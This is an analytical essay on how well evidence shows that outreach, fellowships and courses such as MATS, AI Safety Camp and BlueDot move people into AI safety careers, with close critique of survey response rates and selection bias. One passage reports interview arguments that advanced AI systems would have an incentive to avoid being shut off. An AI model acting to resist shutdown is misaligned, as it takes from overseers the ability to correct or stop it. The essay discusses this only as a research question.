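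Newcomers also responded. The share of new American mathematicians whose first paper was in a Soviet-style field fell from 32.7% in 1989 to about 22% in 2007, and after 1992 it fell 5.5 percentage points relative to the share abroad. Established mathematicians were less likely to make a first move between Soviet-style and other fields if they had at least ten years' experience, and so, Borjas and Doran assume, had tenure, or if they were among the most productive. On the broader measure of movement, tenure made no clear difference.

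The increase in first moves did not appear until about five years after the influx began. Machine learning researchers publish faster than mathematicians, but a panel that ended a year or two after ChatGPT could still have missed much of the response.

This is good evidence that an outside event can change what established researchers work on, but weaker evidence about AI safety. Crowding pushed the mathematicians out of their fields, whereas safety advocates hope that attention will draw people in. ChatGPT might have had both effects, making safety seem more urgent to language researchers while filling their own field with competitors. The added competition would be a reason to leave for safety or for anything else, and the regression would measure only the combined effect.

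### Ninety-seven conversations

An argument can be presented to one person at a time, so its effects should be easier to measure. In February and March 2022, about nine months before ChatGPT's release, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of AI and its risks. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, 92 were randomly selected from submissions to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and five came from outside recommendations.

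The invitation offered researchers payment to take part in a study of how they saw the field. It did not mention AI safety, which should have made the sample less skewed than usual toward people who already cared about the subject. But Gates recalls that fewer than 5% of those emailed replied, and that those who did tended to be sociable, to have time, or to want the money. The median interviewee had started a doctorate six years earlier, and 38 of the 97 were still doctoral students.

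The 11 conversations in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* lasted 40 to 60 minutes, long enough for real argument. Gates asked when, if ever, AI would be able to do all human jobs, and then put two arguments to each researcher. The first was that highly intelligent systems would fail to optimise exactly what their designers intended, and the second was that such systems would have an incentive to avoid being shut off. Of the 97 researchers, 55 accepted the first argument at some point in the conversation, and 55 accepted the second. About three-quarters had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment.

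Of the 55 people who told Gates whether they would work on alignment, three already did and 13 were interested. Nearly all of the 13 said they would first need to learn more or have a specific research question or some incentive. Those who were not interested said, for instance, that they had other priorities or would need to see the problem in current systems. Gates tended to skip the question with people who had rejected the arguments, so 13 out of 55 overstates the interest. The interested people made up 13% of everyone interviewed.

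#### Belief, intention and action

In late July, five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Forty-two (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, but only 12 (15%) said it had led them to take any new action in their work.

A lasting effect on beliefs does not necessarily mean that someone was persuaded. Among those who had accepted the alignment argument in the interview, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with 60% of everyone else. Some of the sceptics may have been persuaded later, but an hour of argument may also have given some of them better reasons for disagreeing. The question did not cover the direction in which their beliefs had changed.

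Interest in alignment did not predict action either. Of the 13 interested researchers, 11 answered the follow-up, and none reported a new action. All 12 researchers who did report one had either said no to working on alignment or given no answer. With numbers this small, that could easily be chance. If the 12 had been distributed at random among the 82, there would have been about a 15% chance that none of the 11 was among them. Still, the result is a reason not to count people who express interest as future safety researchers.

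The follow-up also did not establish what the new actions were. Reading a paper or raising the subject with a student would count. So 12 is probably a generous upper limit on how many people had changed topic by then because of the interview, and the true number may well be zero. Some may have changed later. All of the answers are people's own judgments of what the interview had caused, given to the person who interviewed them.

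Surveys can show who is sympathetic to safety, but they also have difficulty establishing cause. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reexamined a survey of machine learning researchers from the summer of 2022. Those with five years' experience or less rated the risks of advanced AI higher than more experienced researchers did. People who had thought more about such systems also wanted society to give safety research a higher priority. Thinking about the arguments may convince people, or people who are already worried may think about them more. Surveying the same researchers every year would help to separate these explanations, and would also show whether young researchers become less concerned as they get older.

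### Before and after a conference

Unlike Gates's interviews, a 2024 study by Fodor and Tidmarsh had a comparison group, though it covered a different population. They had helped organise a conference in Melbourne in September 2023 for effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and counts risks from AI among its causes. The study compared how attendees changed over the following six months with how people who had not gone changed.

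About 300 people had places at the conference. Of these, 65 completed a survey beforehand, and 38 also completed the follow-up. For comparison, Fodor and Tidmarsh recruited 69 people who did not attend, mostly through the movement's Australian mailing list and Facebook groups, and 40 of them finished. The 20 numerical questions covered friends and events in the movement, donations, the priority given to causes such as AI risk, and how recently people had done things like applying for a grant or a job at one of the movement's organisations.

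For each question, Fodor and Tidmarsh subtracted the non-attendees' average change from the attendees'. Only donations showed a significant effect. Attendees gave A$43 more than before and non-attendees A$1,263 less, a difference of A$1,306. Fodor and Tidmarsh don't believe this effect is real, because the survey asked about the previous six months and the Australian tax year ends in June. Anyone who gives once a year in June would report a donation in September and none in March. When they removed the people this probably affected, the difference fell to A$341 and was no longer significant. Neither group changed much on the other 19 questions, including how much priority AI risk deserved.

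This result could be biased because people choose whether to attend. Beforehand, attendees had been to 5.7 of the movement's events in six months, compared with 3.1 for the others, and had 12.9 friends in it, compared with 4.9. They had also applied for jobs and grants much more recently. The attendees were probably younger, with more students among them, although the survey did not ask about age.

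Constant differences between the two groups drop out of the comparison, so one reader's objection that such different groups made it invalid is too strong. But the method does require that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the conference, which a single survey beforehand cannot test. The comparison could hide a large benefit only if the attendees were about to lose interest and the conference offset that loss almost exactly. This is possible, for instance if people sign up when their enthusiasm peaks, but it would be quite a coincidence across so many questions.

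The small sample is a more serious weakness. According to a power calculation posted in reply, the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points on the behaviour scales, which run from 0 to 5. An 80% chance would require around 200 people in each group. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism, which supports these conferences, replied that most of the benefit probably comes from a few people who find a new job or collaborator. If a tenth of the 38 attendees, or about four people, each moved up two points, the average would rise by about 0.2, and the study would probably miss it. The result is fair evidence against a broad change among attendees, but weak evidence about rare career changes.

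Fodor and Tidmarsh suggest randomly admitting half of about 60 borderline applicants to a future conference. This would prevent self-selection from biasing the comparison, but by the same power calculation 60 is far too few. Another attendee pointed out that the keenest applicants would never be borderline, so the experiment wouldn't measure the effect on the people who perhaps gain most.

### Cold emails to established researchers

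Arkose, a non-profit organisation, tried to turn conversations like Gates's into a regular service for experienced machine learning professionals. Between December 2023 and June 2025 it held one-to-one calls with 311 of them. It found 179 by emailing researchers who had papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR. The rest came mainly through referrals and applications, and tended to already know more about safety. In an earlier appeal for funds, Arkose judged that 46% of the people it had reached by email had known nothing about AI safety, and that another 25% had been sympathetic but largely unfamiliar with it.

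Arkose reports that 78% of professionals said their first call had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is 78% of the 52% who filled in a feedback form immediately afterwards, or about 126 people. If everyone who skipped the form would have said no, the share would be 41%. The figure also combines people who had never heard of AI safety with people from fellowships such as MATS, for whom an introduction to a funder might speed up a move they had already decided on.

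Arkose also sent a form after six months and reported that people had taken "a variety of concrete actions." Its closing announcement gives no figures on later career changes or publications, and Arkose had said earlier that it could not publish all of its analysis. It closed for lack of money, after applying to all the major funders and getting little feedback. Arkose guessed that funders may have worried that clumsy outreach would put senior people off. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether the calls worked.

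Arkose's standard of success was to bring forward a senior researcher's involvement by one to three months, which it considered a great outcome. This is reasonable to value, but it differs from causing a researcher to switch topics, and yearly panel data would barely show it. If moves are spread evenly over the year, bringing each one forward by two months changes the recorded year for only one in six. After a few years, the number of people in safety would be the same as without Arkose's calls.

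Outreach of this kind is well suited to an experiment. Gates's invitations were already partly one, because chance decided which authors got an email, and those who got none are a fair comparison group. But few people reply, so any effect would be hard to detect. To use invented and generous figures, suppose that 5% of those emailed agree to talk, and that talking triples their chance of moving into safety, from 5% to 15%. The emailed group as a whole would then move at a rate of 5.5% instead of 5%. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 31,000 people in each group, and Gates probably emailed only around 2,000.

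Randomising after people have agreed to a call would require far fewer people. Assuming the same invented effect, it would take about 280, with 140 getting a call straight away and 140 having to wait, which is fewer than the 311 people Arkose spoke to. The wait would need to be at least a year, and even then papers would often appear too late to count, so the outcome would have to be something quicker, such as starting a safety project or taking a safety job.

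## Where graduates of AI safety programmes go

Fellowships and bootcamps take far more time than a call with Arkose, and the organisations that run them often check afterwards what their graduates are doing. These follow-ups provide most of the published evidence on how people enter AI safety through training, but none has a comparison group.

### What a fellowship involves

Each MATS fellow does a research project under a mentor, often from an AI company, a government institute or a safety non-profit. The autumn 2026 fellowship ran for ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, mostly in Berkeley and London. MATS paid fellows $5,000 a month, gave them another $8,000 a month for computing, and covered housing, meals and travel. It now has three intakes a year, and a recent one had about 120 fellows.

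About three-quarters of fellows continue into an extension of six to twelve months, which MATS also funds. A follow-up six months after the main programme could therefore find many of them doing safety research because MATS is still paying for it.

Most fellows are near the start of their careers. Among the alumni who answered a 2024 survey, 40% had no degree above a bachelor's, 40% had a master's and 20% had a doctorate. Some of those without a doctorate were doctoral students, but few can have been established machine learning researchers switching from another topic.

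### What MATS alumni report

In early to mid-2024, MATS surveyed everyone from its first four programmes, which ran between winter 2021–22 and summer 2023, and 72 people (46%) replied. Of these respondents, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (methods to stop an AI system doing harm even if its goals are wrong), and another 29% were doing alignment research independently.

A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom 85 did not reply. The 78% is 56 people. If none of the 85 worked on alignment, the true share would be 36%, and if all of them did, it would be 90%. Neither extreme is likely, but if half of them did, the share would be 63%. People who have left the field have less reason to answer a safety programme's survey, so 78% is probably too high. (Some of those who stayed may simply have been too busy to reply.)

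Looking up where people work would narrow the range, as it would for researchers who stop publishing. *Survey Non-Response Bias in the Evaluation of the Ready to Work* (Klerman and Herr, 2022) describes an American job-training trial in which the evaluators had official records of earnings and employment for essentially everyone, so those results did not depend on who answered a survey. No government keeps a register of AI safety jobs, but most researchers' employers are publicly known. When a reader asked in 2024 how many alumni had gone to AI companies, MATS replied that it was looking up where each of them worked.

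The survey's answer categories are also open to interpretation. Only one respondent in the analysis (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. Two more chose that category but replied too late for the analysis. MATS lists the three jobs. One was on a team at Anthropic that trains new models, one combined that kind of training with alignment, and one was with start-ups meant to improve safety. Someone else might well have classified the last two as safety work.

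#### Credit for papers and jobs

Of the respondents, 68% had published alignment research during or after the programme, most commonly as a post on LessWrong, an online forum. MATS reports that 78% said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. The 78% is presumably a share of those who had published, since it is larger than 68%.

Pooling the two answers makes the programme's influence look larger than the answers justify. Suppose that "possibly" means a 20% chance that the publication depended on MATS, and "probably" a 70% chance. (These chances are invented, as is the split that follows.) If 50 of every 100 people with publications said "possibly" and 28 said "probably", the expected number of publications that depended on MATS is:

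50 × 0.2 + 28 × 0.7 = 29.6

The pooled figure is 78, but the answers would support a claim of about 30. With the split reversed, they would support about 41.

Respondents could also choose several answers. One who had organised two alignment conferences said that probably no version of them would have happened without MATS, that MATS had sped them up by less than six months, and that it had sped them up by more than six months. Perhaps the answers referred to different conferences, but it is hard to estimate MATS's effect from them.

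Even if a paper probably would not have existed without MATS, that does not show that MATS changed the author's career. A project that a fellow did with a MATS mentor would almost certainly not have existed without MATS, but the fellow might have written a different safety paper that year.

Of the MATS alumni who responded, 54% had applied for at least one job and got past the first round of interviews. Of those who gave details, 64% had accepted an offer. Only 8% said that MATS had contributed nothing to their progress, while 49% said it had improved their skills and 38% said it had given them credentials an employer would recognise. This is good evidence that alumni found the programme useful, but weak evidence that they would be doing something else without it, because a fellowship can help with an application that would have succeeded anyway.

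Thirty percent of respondents said they would have taken part without any stipend, which raises more doubt about the programme's effect than any other answer. The stipend was $4,800 a month in summer 2023, so these people were willing to give up a good deal of money, and anyone that keen might have found another way into the field. But their answer could equally mean that they valued the mentors and the other fellows highly. Among alumni, 72% rated the mentors and 82% rated the other fellows as a significant part of the benefit or the most valuable part. Respondents also answered after the programme, when they knew how it had turned out.

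Some respondents had negative or mixed views of the programme's effect on them, which an average of the positive answers leaves out. One said that the programme had left them feeling out of place and had slowed their involvement in safety. Another said that they would probably not have gone into technical research without MATS and were unsure whether that was for the better.

#### The 2025 survey and the current figure

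MATS surveyed its alumni again in the third quarter of 2025. It received 123 replies and analysed the 106 from cohorts for which it had application data. MATS warns that the survey was "heavily skewed toward engaged/successful alumni" and treats the results as an upper bound on its impact.

The employment results are hard to use. In the table, 83% or more of respondents in every cohort work at a safety organisation, but the written summary gives a range of 50% to 80% or more. Across all cohorts combined, 95% of respondents work at a safety organisation and 81% at a frontier lab, a company that builds the most advanced AI models. Both figures can be true only if at least three-quarters of respondents were counted in both groups.

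About 79% of respondents from the five oldest cohorts in the table had published since MATS, compared with 36% of those from the two newest. The newest cohorts had had less time to publish, so the gap need not mean that the programme has become worse at producing researchers.

In its call for applications to the summer 2026 fellowship, MATS says it has had 446 fellows so far. It reports that about 80% of alumni work directly in AI safety or security and around 10% have co-founded a start-up in the field. The 80% figure is close to the 78% from 2024, but "safety or security" is broader than the alignment work that the earlier figure covered. The call gives no response rate and doesn't define what counts as working in safety or security, so the similarity is weak evidence that the figures are accurate.

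### Counting from public profiles

For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay went through LinkedIn by hand and recorded 647 people who listed one of nine fellowships. MATS was the largest, with 218 people, followed by GovAI (118), which trains researchers in AI governance, and ERA (84), a research fellowship. Two of the smaller fellowships, Talos and Tarbell, concentrate on placing people in jobs. The dataset covers careers in policy and journalism as well as technical research.

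Of the 647 people, 80 (12.4%) had done another fellowship before the one for which Clay recorded them, and 72 (11.1%) did another after it. Since 139 people had done at least one other fellowship, 13 must have done one before and one after. ERA's fellows more often did another fellowship after (20.2%) than before (9.5%), while MATS fellows more often did one before (15.1%) than after (6.9%).

Clay infers from the 12.4% that fellowships mostly recruit from outside the usual sequence of programmes. He may be right, but he also notes that people are less likely to list junior programmes on LinkedIn, so the true figure is probably higher. Someone with no earlier fellowship could also have spent years reading about alignment or taken an online course.

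He was also surprised that so many went on to another fellowship, and thought it inefficient. One reader compared it to a student doing several internships before graduating, and another pointed out that some people need six months to change career instead of three. Repeat fellowships make placement rates harder to interpret. A person on a second fellowship is doing safety work but hasn't yet found a lasting job in it, and if they find one, both programmes can count them as a success.

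#### Who stayed in safety

Clay estimates that 80% of these people still work in AI safety, most of them at non-profits, but he describes this as only a rough indication. He worked quickly, used AI tools to extract the data, and relied on his own judgement, without a formal definition, to decide who counted. When a reader asked about frontier labs, he estimated that about 4.5%, or around 30 people, had gone to them to work outside the teams explicitly devoted to safety. He did not say how many of those 30 worked on capabilities, which was the reader's main question.

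The 80% figure is probably too high. Some of the profiles belonged to people who were still on a fellowship and so were bound to be in safety. Clay also thinks he found only a third to a half of all alumni, because the rest don't mention the fellowship on LinkedIn. People who have moved to another field have less reason to mention it. If, for illustration, half of the missing alumni work in safety, the overall share is between 60% and 65%. Some senior safety researchers may also leave the fellowship off their profiles, perhaps to avoid unwanted messages, which would bias the figure downward.

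A later audit of the field dates Clay's dataset to January 2024, almost certainly wrongly. MATS had only about 157 alumni from its programmes up to summer 2023, so Clay could hardly have found 218 MATS profiles by January 2024 if he was finding at most half of the alumni. A reader's comment on the dataset also cites 446 fellows, the figure MATS was using in the winter of 2025–26, so the dataset probably dates from about then. The audit criticises the lack of response to Clay's request for help estimating how many fellows would have entered safety anyway, but if he made it in early 2026, people had only months to respond.

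### What the programmes publish

The 2026 audit covered 17 programmes that train or place people in AI safety, including MATS, AI Safety Camp, BlueDot Impact and the Anthropic Fellows. Its author specialises in evaluation and has no connection to any of the programmes. The author first searched for outcome figures with an AI tool, then checked each figure against the programme's own page.

| Published by the programme | Programmes, out of 17 |
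|---|---|
| A comparison group, or a follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| The full cost per outcome | 1 |
| The response rate of the survey behind its outcome claims | 2 |
| Caveats next to the headline figure | 2 |

The only evidence programmes gave about what would have happened without them was participants' own opinions. Some of the most impressive percentages appeared only in promotional material. LASR Labs, a London research programme, reported that 90% of its alumni were in safety or security only in recruitment posts, and Talos gave its 70% figure (58 of 83) only in an appeal for donations. Several programmes published different figures in different places, apparently because they had updated them rather than out of dishonesty.

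Some figures also measure research output rather than careers. Anthropic reports that over 65% of its more than 200 fellows have published work from their fellowship. This is a reasonable measure of the fellowship's productivity, but a fellow could publish and then return to an unrelated job.

#### The reply from MATS

Ryan Kidd of MATS replied that the programme mainly aims to speed talented people into AI safety careers, not to be the sole reason anyone gets hired. He added that MATS deliberately picks the strongest applicants, who would presumably take a full-time safety job if they could get one, because it pays more and carries more prestige than a fellowship. This is a fair argument that most fellows had no such job waiting for them, but it doesn't show that they would still have lacked one a year later. It is therefore better evidence that MATS speeds people up than that it changes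 where they end up.

Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed, unpublished investigations of MATS's impact, and that he expected it had done the same for its other large grantees. He argued that the funder's staff might judge safety programmes better than outside evaluators who know less about the field, though he agreed that a capable independent team would be preferable. Other readers objected that choosing grants is a different skill from measuring effects. Outsiders cannot check whether the investigations, which may well be good, compared fellows with anyone else. A funder can also decide that a programme is its best available option without knowing how many careers it changed.

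MATS has since conceded part of the criticism. In a September 2026 job advertisement, *Impact Analyst* (2026), it says its understanding of its own impact is more qualitative than it should be, although it directs tens of millions of dollars a year. The analyst will collect data on fellows' careers and estimate what an additional fellow or mentor adds, instead of counting outcomes.

#### ML4Good's response

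The audit prompted ML4Good to publish an impact assessment (ML4Good, 2026) that it had previously used only in a funding application. ML4Good runs free eight-day residential bootcamps, with one track for people with a technical background and another for governance and strategy. Its assessment includes a response rate, an attempt to extrapolate to alumni who did not reply, the full cost per outcome, and caveats, which is more than the audit found for nearly all of the 17 programmes.

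ML4Good chose its outcome measures after the bootcamps had taken place but before it surveyed alumni. It therefore couldn't pick whichever survey answer looked best, but staff could still have chosen measures on which they already knew alumni had done well. The assessment has no comparison group, though ML4Good says it will aim to include one for its next cohort.

### How many careers AI Safety Camp changed

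AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into project teams with a research mentor for a few weeks. Its organisers commissioned Arb Research's *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, which Sam Holton and Misha Yagudin published in January 2024. Unlike the MATS surveys and Clay's dataset, the assessment tries to estimate how many participants became safety researchers only because of the programme.

Holton and Yagudin looked up 101 people who had attended the fourth, fifth and sixth camps, all held online. Of these, 21 had no publications on AI or AI safety before the camp but had at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project or anything that grew out of it. Holton and Yagudin then excluded those with previous research experience in AI or related fields, which left 8 people, or 7.9% of the 101, who had plausibly changed direction because of the camp.

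A survey of participants from every camp received 24 replies from about 249 people. Four respondents said the camp was pivotal in getting them to start alignment research, and eight said it nudged them in a direction they were already taking. The four are 16.7% of respondents, but only 1.6% of all participants if the camp was pivotal for nobody else.

Arb Research considers 7.9% the most reasonable of these estimates and puts the likely range at 5% to 10%. With 100 participants a year and an annual budget of between $60,000 and $300,000, the cost of each new researcher could be as low as:

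$60,000 / (0.10 × 100) = $6,000

or as high as:

$300,000 / (0.05 × 100) = $60,000

The summary's narrower range of $12,000 to $30,000 comes from pairing the low budget with the low rate and the high budget with the high rate.

The range of 5% to 10% is also too narrow. With 8 cases in a sample of 101 people, chance alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 4% to 15%. The count also depends on a judgement about who changed direction because of the camp, and Holton and Yagudin acknowledge that participants were already interested in safety and might have entered the field without it.

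More basically, the method excludes people who were already doing machine learning research. Someone who had published on computer vision before the camp and on alignment afterwards would not be among the 21, because they already had a publication on AI. The second step would remove someone who had done research without publishing it. The 7.9% therefore estimates how many newcomers the camp produced and leaves out the topic switches that a researcher panel would be used to find.

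The assessment was less independent than most outside evaluations. Arb Research discloses that its directors, including Yagudin, had attended the camp, and that they and the camp's organisers could comment on the report before publication, although Holton investigated independently. One respondent who called the camp pivotal was a co-founder of Arb Research. Holton says he had expected to find almost nobody whose path had changed and was surprised to find several clear cases. The modest result also counts in the assessment's favour.

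In the same survey, 17 of the 24 respondents (71%) worked on AI safety or had side projects in it. A programme that published only that figure would look about nine times as effective as the 7.9% suggests. The two percentages come from different groups of participants, but most of the gap is surely because the 71% counts everyone in safety, while the 7.9% tries to count only those who are there because of the camp.

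### Arriving, arriving sooner and arriving at all

People use placement rates to support three different claims: that graduates are now in AI safety, that they got there sooner, and that they would not otherwise have got there. An invented group of 100 fellows shows how far these can diverge:

| Years after the fellowship | In safety | Would be in safety without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
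| 1 | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| 2 | 80 | 45 | 35 |
| 3 | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| 4 | 80 | 70 | 10 |
| 5 | 80 | 70 | 10 |

The placement rate is 80% in every year from the second onwards. The effect on participants falls from 40 percentage points to 10 as people who would have come anyway catch up. If Aₜ is the number in safety in year t and Bₜ is the number who would have been there without the fellowship, the total gain over five years is:

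Σ(Aₜ − Bₜ) = 40 + 35 + 20 + 10 + 10 = 115 researcher-years

Ten people would not have entered the field within five years without the fellowship. If they all arrived in the first year, they account for 50 of the 115 researcher-years. The other 65 come from people who would have entered within that time anyway but arrived sooner because of the fellowship. A programme can therefore do a lot of good mainly by bringing people into the field sooner, as Kidd says MATS aims to do. This matters more to someone who believes, as he does, that human-level AI is only a few years away.

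Public profiles are enough to show that graduates work in AI safety, provided somebody also records who was already in the field before the programme. Showing that graduates arrived sooner because of the programme requires dates and an estimate of when they would have arrived otherwise. Alumni surveys offer little evidence on this. In 2024, 10% of MATS alumni said that the programme had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months, but neither figure measures how soon they started a career. BlueDot Impact's *2022 AI alignment course impact* reports the two effects separately. It estimates that 20 graduates would not otherwise be working on safety, and says that the course sped up 85.

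The organisations that MATS alumni founded divide in the same way. Timaeus, which studies how models develop during training, told MATS that a research agenda like its own would probably have emerged anyway, but more than a year later. A founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, said it would not exist without MATS. But AI Safety Camp's organisers also list two Apollo founders among their alumni. Both programmes may have been necessary, so each could correctly claim that Apollo would not exist without it, but adding up these claims would count Apollo twice.

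A funder who wants the field to grow needs to know whether graduates take jobs that equally good applicants would have filled. If they do, the programme has changed who does safety work but not how much gets done, even if the graduates would otherwise have done something else. The benefits that alumni report make this a real possibility. In the 2025 survey, 32 respondents credited MATS with improving their skills, 30 with strengthening their CV and 21 with a reference from their mentor. A stronger CV and a reference help mainly by putting one applicant ahead of another. Employers are better placed than alumni to say whom they would have hired instead, but the audit found no programme that had published employers' answers.

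## How far programmes select people already headed for safety work

A placement rate mixes what a programme did for people with whom it took in the first place. To separate the two, statisticians give each person two outcomes, of which anyone can observe only one. Let Y(1) be 1 if a researcher would be working on safety two years after taking part in a programme, and 0 if not. Let Y(0) be the outcome for the same researcher on the same date without the programme. D is 1 for people who took part and 0 for everyone else, and E is an average over the people described after the bar. Then:

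E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | D = 1] + (E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0])

The left side is the observed gap between participants and non-participants. The first term on the right is the effect on participants, and the bracket is the selection bias. The equation holds for any programme because it only subtracts and adds back E[Y(0) | D = 1], the share of participants who would have entered safety work anyway. In the earlier invented example of 100 fellows, that share was 45%, so the gap of 40 points consisted of an effect of 15 and a bias of 25.

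The selection bias is almost certainly positive for fellowships that compete for the keenest applicants, but it could be negative for a course that took only people whom every safety organisation had turned down.

### Who applies and whom the programme picks

People decide whether to apply, and then the programme decides whom to accept. Both decisions can add to the bias. Rejected applicants have made the first decision but failed the second, so they show where the bias comes from:

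E[Y(0) | accepted] − E[Y(0) | never applied] = (E[Y(0) | accepted] − E[Y(0) | rejected]) + (E[Y(0) | rejected] − E[Y(0) | never applied])

Suppose that in the same example, 40% of rejected applicants end up in safety, compared with 20% of researchers who never applied. Then 20 of the 25 points of bias come from who applied and 5 from whom the programme picked, so comparing fellows with rejected applicants would remove 20 points. If instead 25% of rejected applicants ended up in safety, 20 points would come from the programme's choices, and the same comparison would remove only 5.

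Economists have divided selection into even finer steps for job training. In *Three Essays on the Economics of Evaluating Social Programs*, Smith (1996) studied a large American scheme for people on low incomes, set up under the Job Training Partnership Act. He and James Heckman followed people from eligibility through awareness of the scheme, acceptance and enrolment. A recent change in employment, such as losing a job, affected selection mostly between awareness and acceptance. They also found some evidence, mostly between acceptance and enrolment, of cream-skimming, in which staff favour the people who are easiest to place in work. The scheme's performance standards gave staff a reason to do this. A safety programme that advertises its placement rate has a similar incentive, though its staff may not act on it.

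Some programmes may select people mainly through the effort of applying. *Yale EA's Fellowship Application Scores Were Not Predictive* reports that interview scores for a fellowship run by Yale's effective altruism group did little to identify who would be most engaged later. Applicants had already filled in a form, done some reading, and booked and attended an interview. The organisers think these steps had removed most of the uninterested people, leaving little difference for the scores to detect. This is one student group's experience, but BlueDot's early courses also combined heavy self-selection with light screening.

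### What BlueDot's 2022 course changed

BlueDot offered places on its 2022 alignment course to 342 of 450 applicants. It judged from their application forms and CVs that 18 of the 342 already worked on safety. Two years later, it searched for all 342 online, sent out a survey, and counted 123 who worked on safety full-time or nearly full-time.

Of the additional 105 people who moved into safety, 85 (about four-fifths) had said when they applied to the course that they wanted a career in safety, and had tentative plans for getting one. The other 20 had planned a different career or had no plan.

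Assume that the 20 moved because of the course, and that each of the 85 would have moved by early 2024 anyway with probability p. The effect per person offered a place is then:

(20 + 85(1 − p)) / 342

At BlueDot's figure of about £440 per student, the whole course cost around £150,000, which gives a cost for each person it moved:

| Chance that each of the 85 would have moved anyway (p) | People moved by the course | Effect, in percentage points | Cost per person moved |
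|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 105 | 31 | £1,400 |
| 0.5 | 62.5 | 18 | £2,400 |
| 0.9 | 28.5 | 8 | £5,300 |
| 1 | 20 | 6 | £7,500 |

The top row is the before-and-after comparison, which assumes that nobody would have moved without the course. That is very hard to believe of 85 people who had said they wanted to move. A p between 0.5 and 0.9 seems plausible for people with plans and two years to act on them, but nothing BlueDot has published rules out 0.2, which would put the effect at 26 points. Some of the 85 may also have been less committed than they said on their forms, because applicants to a safety course have a reason to sound keen on a safety career.

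Even the estimate in the bottom row may be too high. BlueDot says in its analysis that "most of the 20" would not otherwise be in the field, but it counts all 20 in its conclusion. If the course was decisive for only 11, the effect at p = 1 would be 3 points. The calculation also assumes that the course put nobody off, but some people who would otherwise have gone into safety may have learned from the readings that they didn't like it.

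The calculation also assumes that the original 18 are still in safety and would have stayed without the course. It divides by all 342 people offered a place, although BlueDot had no reliable record of who attended. If a quarter of them never took part and the course had no effect on them, the effect at p = 0.5 on those who did take part would be 24 points instead of 18.

Finally, the table does not count any time the course saved people who would have entered safety by early 2024 anyway. BlueDot says that saving people this time was most of what it did for the 85.

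### Whom MATS picks

MATS is much more selective than BlueDot's course was, so its choice of participants could matter more. MATS (2026) analysed its selection process over five cohorts, most closely for the summer 2026 fellowship. It reports that 2,203 people applied and 804 reached the stage of applying to particular mentors (*How many applicants made it to each stage?*). Of those 804, 189 were ranked by at least one mentor or team of mentors as someone they might take. MATS made offers to 126 of the 189 and put the other 63 on a waiting list.

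MATS asked applicants to put AI risks in order and scored each answer from 0 to 100 for agreement with a reference ordering. *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* divides the applicants into fifths by this score. Mentors ranked 3.8% of applicants in the lowest fifth and 15.1% in the highest, and the share rose with each fifth.

MATS summarises the relationship with an AUC of 0.646. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen applicant whom a mentor ranked had a higher score than a randomly chosen applicant whom no mentor ranked, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 would mean the score was no better than chance, and 1 would mean it separated the two groups perfectly.

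So the people who get in tend to be those who already see AI risks roughly as MATS does. The score is only an indirect sign of who would have entered safety anyway, since it may also reflect how much thought someone put into the form. MATS attributes most of the relationship to low scorers rarely reaching the mentors. But among the 791 applicants to its main research track who did, the AUC was still 0.612, so the score was still predictive at that stage.

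MATS also asked applicants which kinds of safety activity they had taken part in, such as courses and research programmes. The number of kinds predicted almost nothing, with an AUC of 0.525. This count treats a long research project and a short course as equal, so the result does not show that MATS has no preference for people already on their way into the field. Length of involvement predicted slightly better, with an AUC of 0.597 among the 1,235 applicants who gave a usable answer.

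Having applied to MATS in an earlier round may be a better sign of prior inclination. *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* reports that mentors ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Returning applicants were about a quarter of the pool but 46% of those whom mentors ranked (86 of 188). They may have gained experience since their earlier application, or stronger applicants may have been more willing to try again. MATS did not ask which round they had applied to, so its data cannot separate these explanations.

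MATS also gives extra credit for relevant experience. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* sets out the formula that largely determined who reached the mentors in the main research track:

score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Before adding up the scores for research, technical skills and soft skills, MATS multiplied the research score by 1 if an applicant's experience directly matched the mentors' topics, by 0.85 if it was adjacent and by 0.6 if it was distant. An applicant with 4 for research, 3 for technical skills and 3 for soft skills would score 3.5 with directly relevant experience but 2.7 with distant experience. That difference can affect whether an applicant reaches the mentors, because almost everyone in the top fifth of scores did, compared with 58% of the next fifth and 31% of the middle fifth.

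This is a sensible way to find people who can do useful work within a few months. But it disadvantages an able computer vision researcher who has never worked on safety, the kind of person whose career a fellowship could change most. References from people at safety organisations also predicted selection better than any other type of reference MATS examined. Some of those referees may be better judges of the work, but an applicant with such a reference already has a contact in the field.

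### Why mentors' choices are hard to predict

Mentors rate fellows during the programme on their skills, their research, their knowledge of safety and their commitment to its aims. In *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, MATS tried to predict the average of these ratings from applications, using 57, 67 and 55 fellows from three successive cohorts. The features explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation. (MATS's own text puts all three below 25%, which is true only of the first.)

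Even these figures are probably too high. With k predictors and n people, random predictors explain k/(n − 1) of the variation on average. Judging by MATS's list of features, there were about five predictors for the first cohort and nine for each of the other two. Random predictors would then explain roughly 9%, 14% and 17% of the variation, so the result for the first cohort is no better than chance.

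If nobody can tell much about future researchers from their applications, near-miss applicants are probably very similar to the people who just got in and would make a good comparison group. But mentors may notice something missing from the data, since they can interview applicants, set them work tests and hear from referees. If they use this information to pick the most committed people, two applicants with identical forms could have very different chances of entering safety without MATS. Comparing people with similar forms would then leave much of the bias in place.

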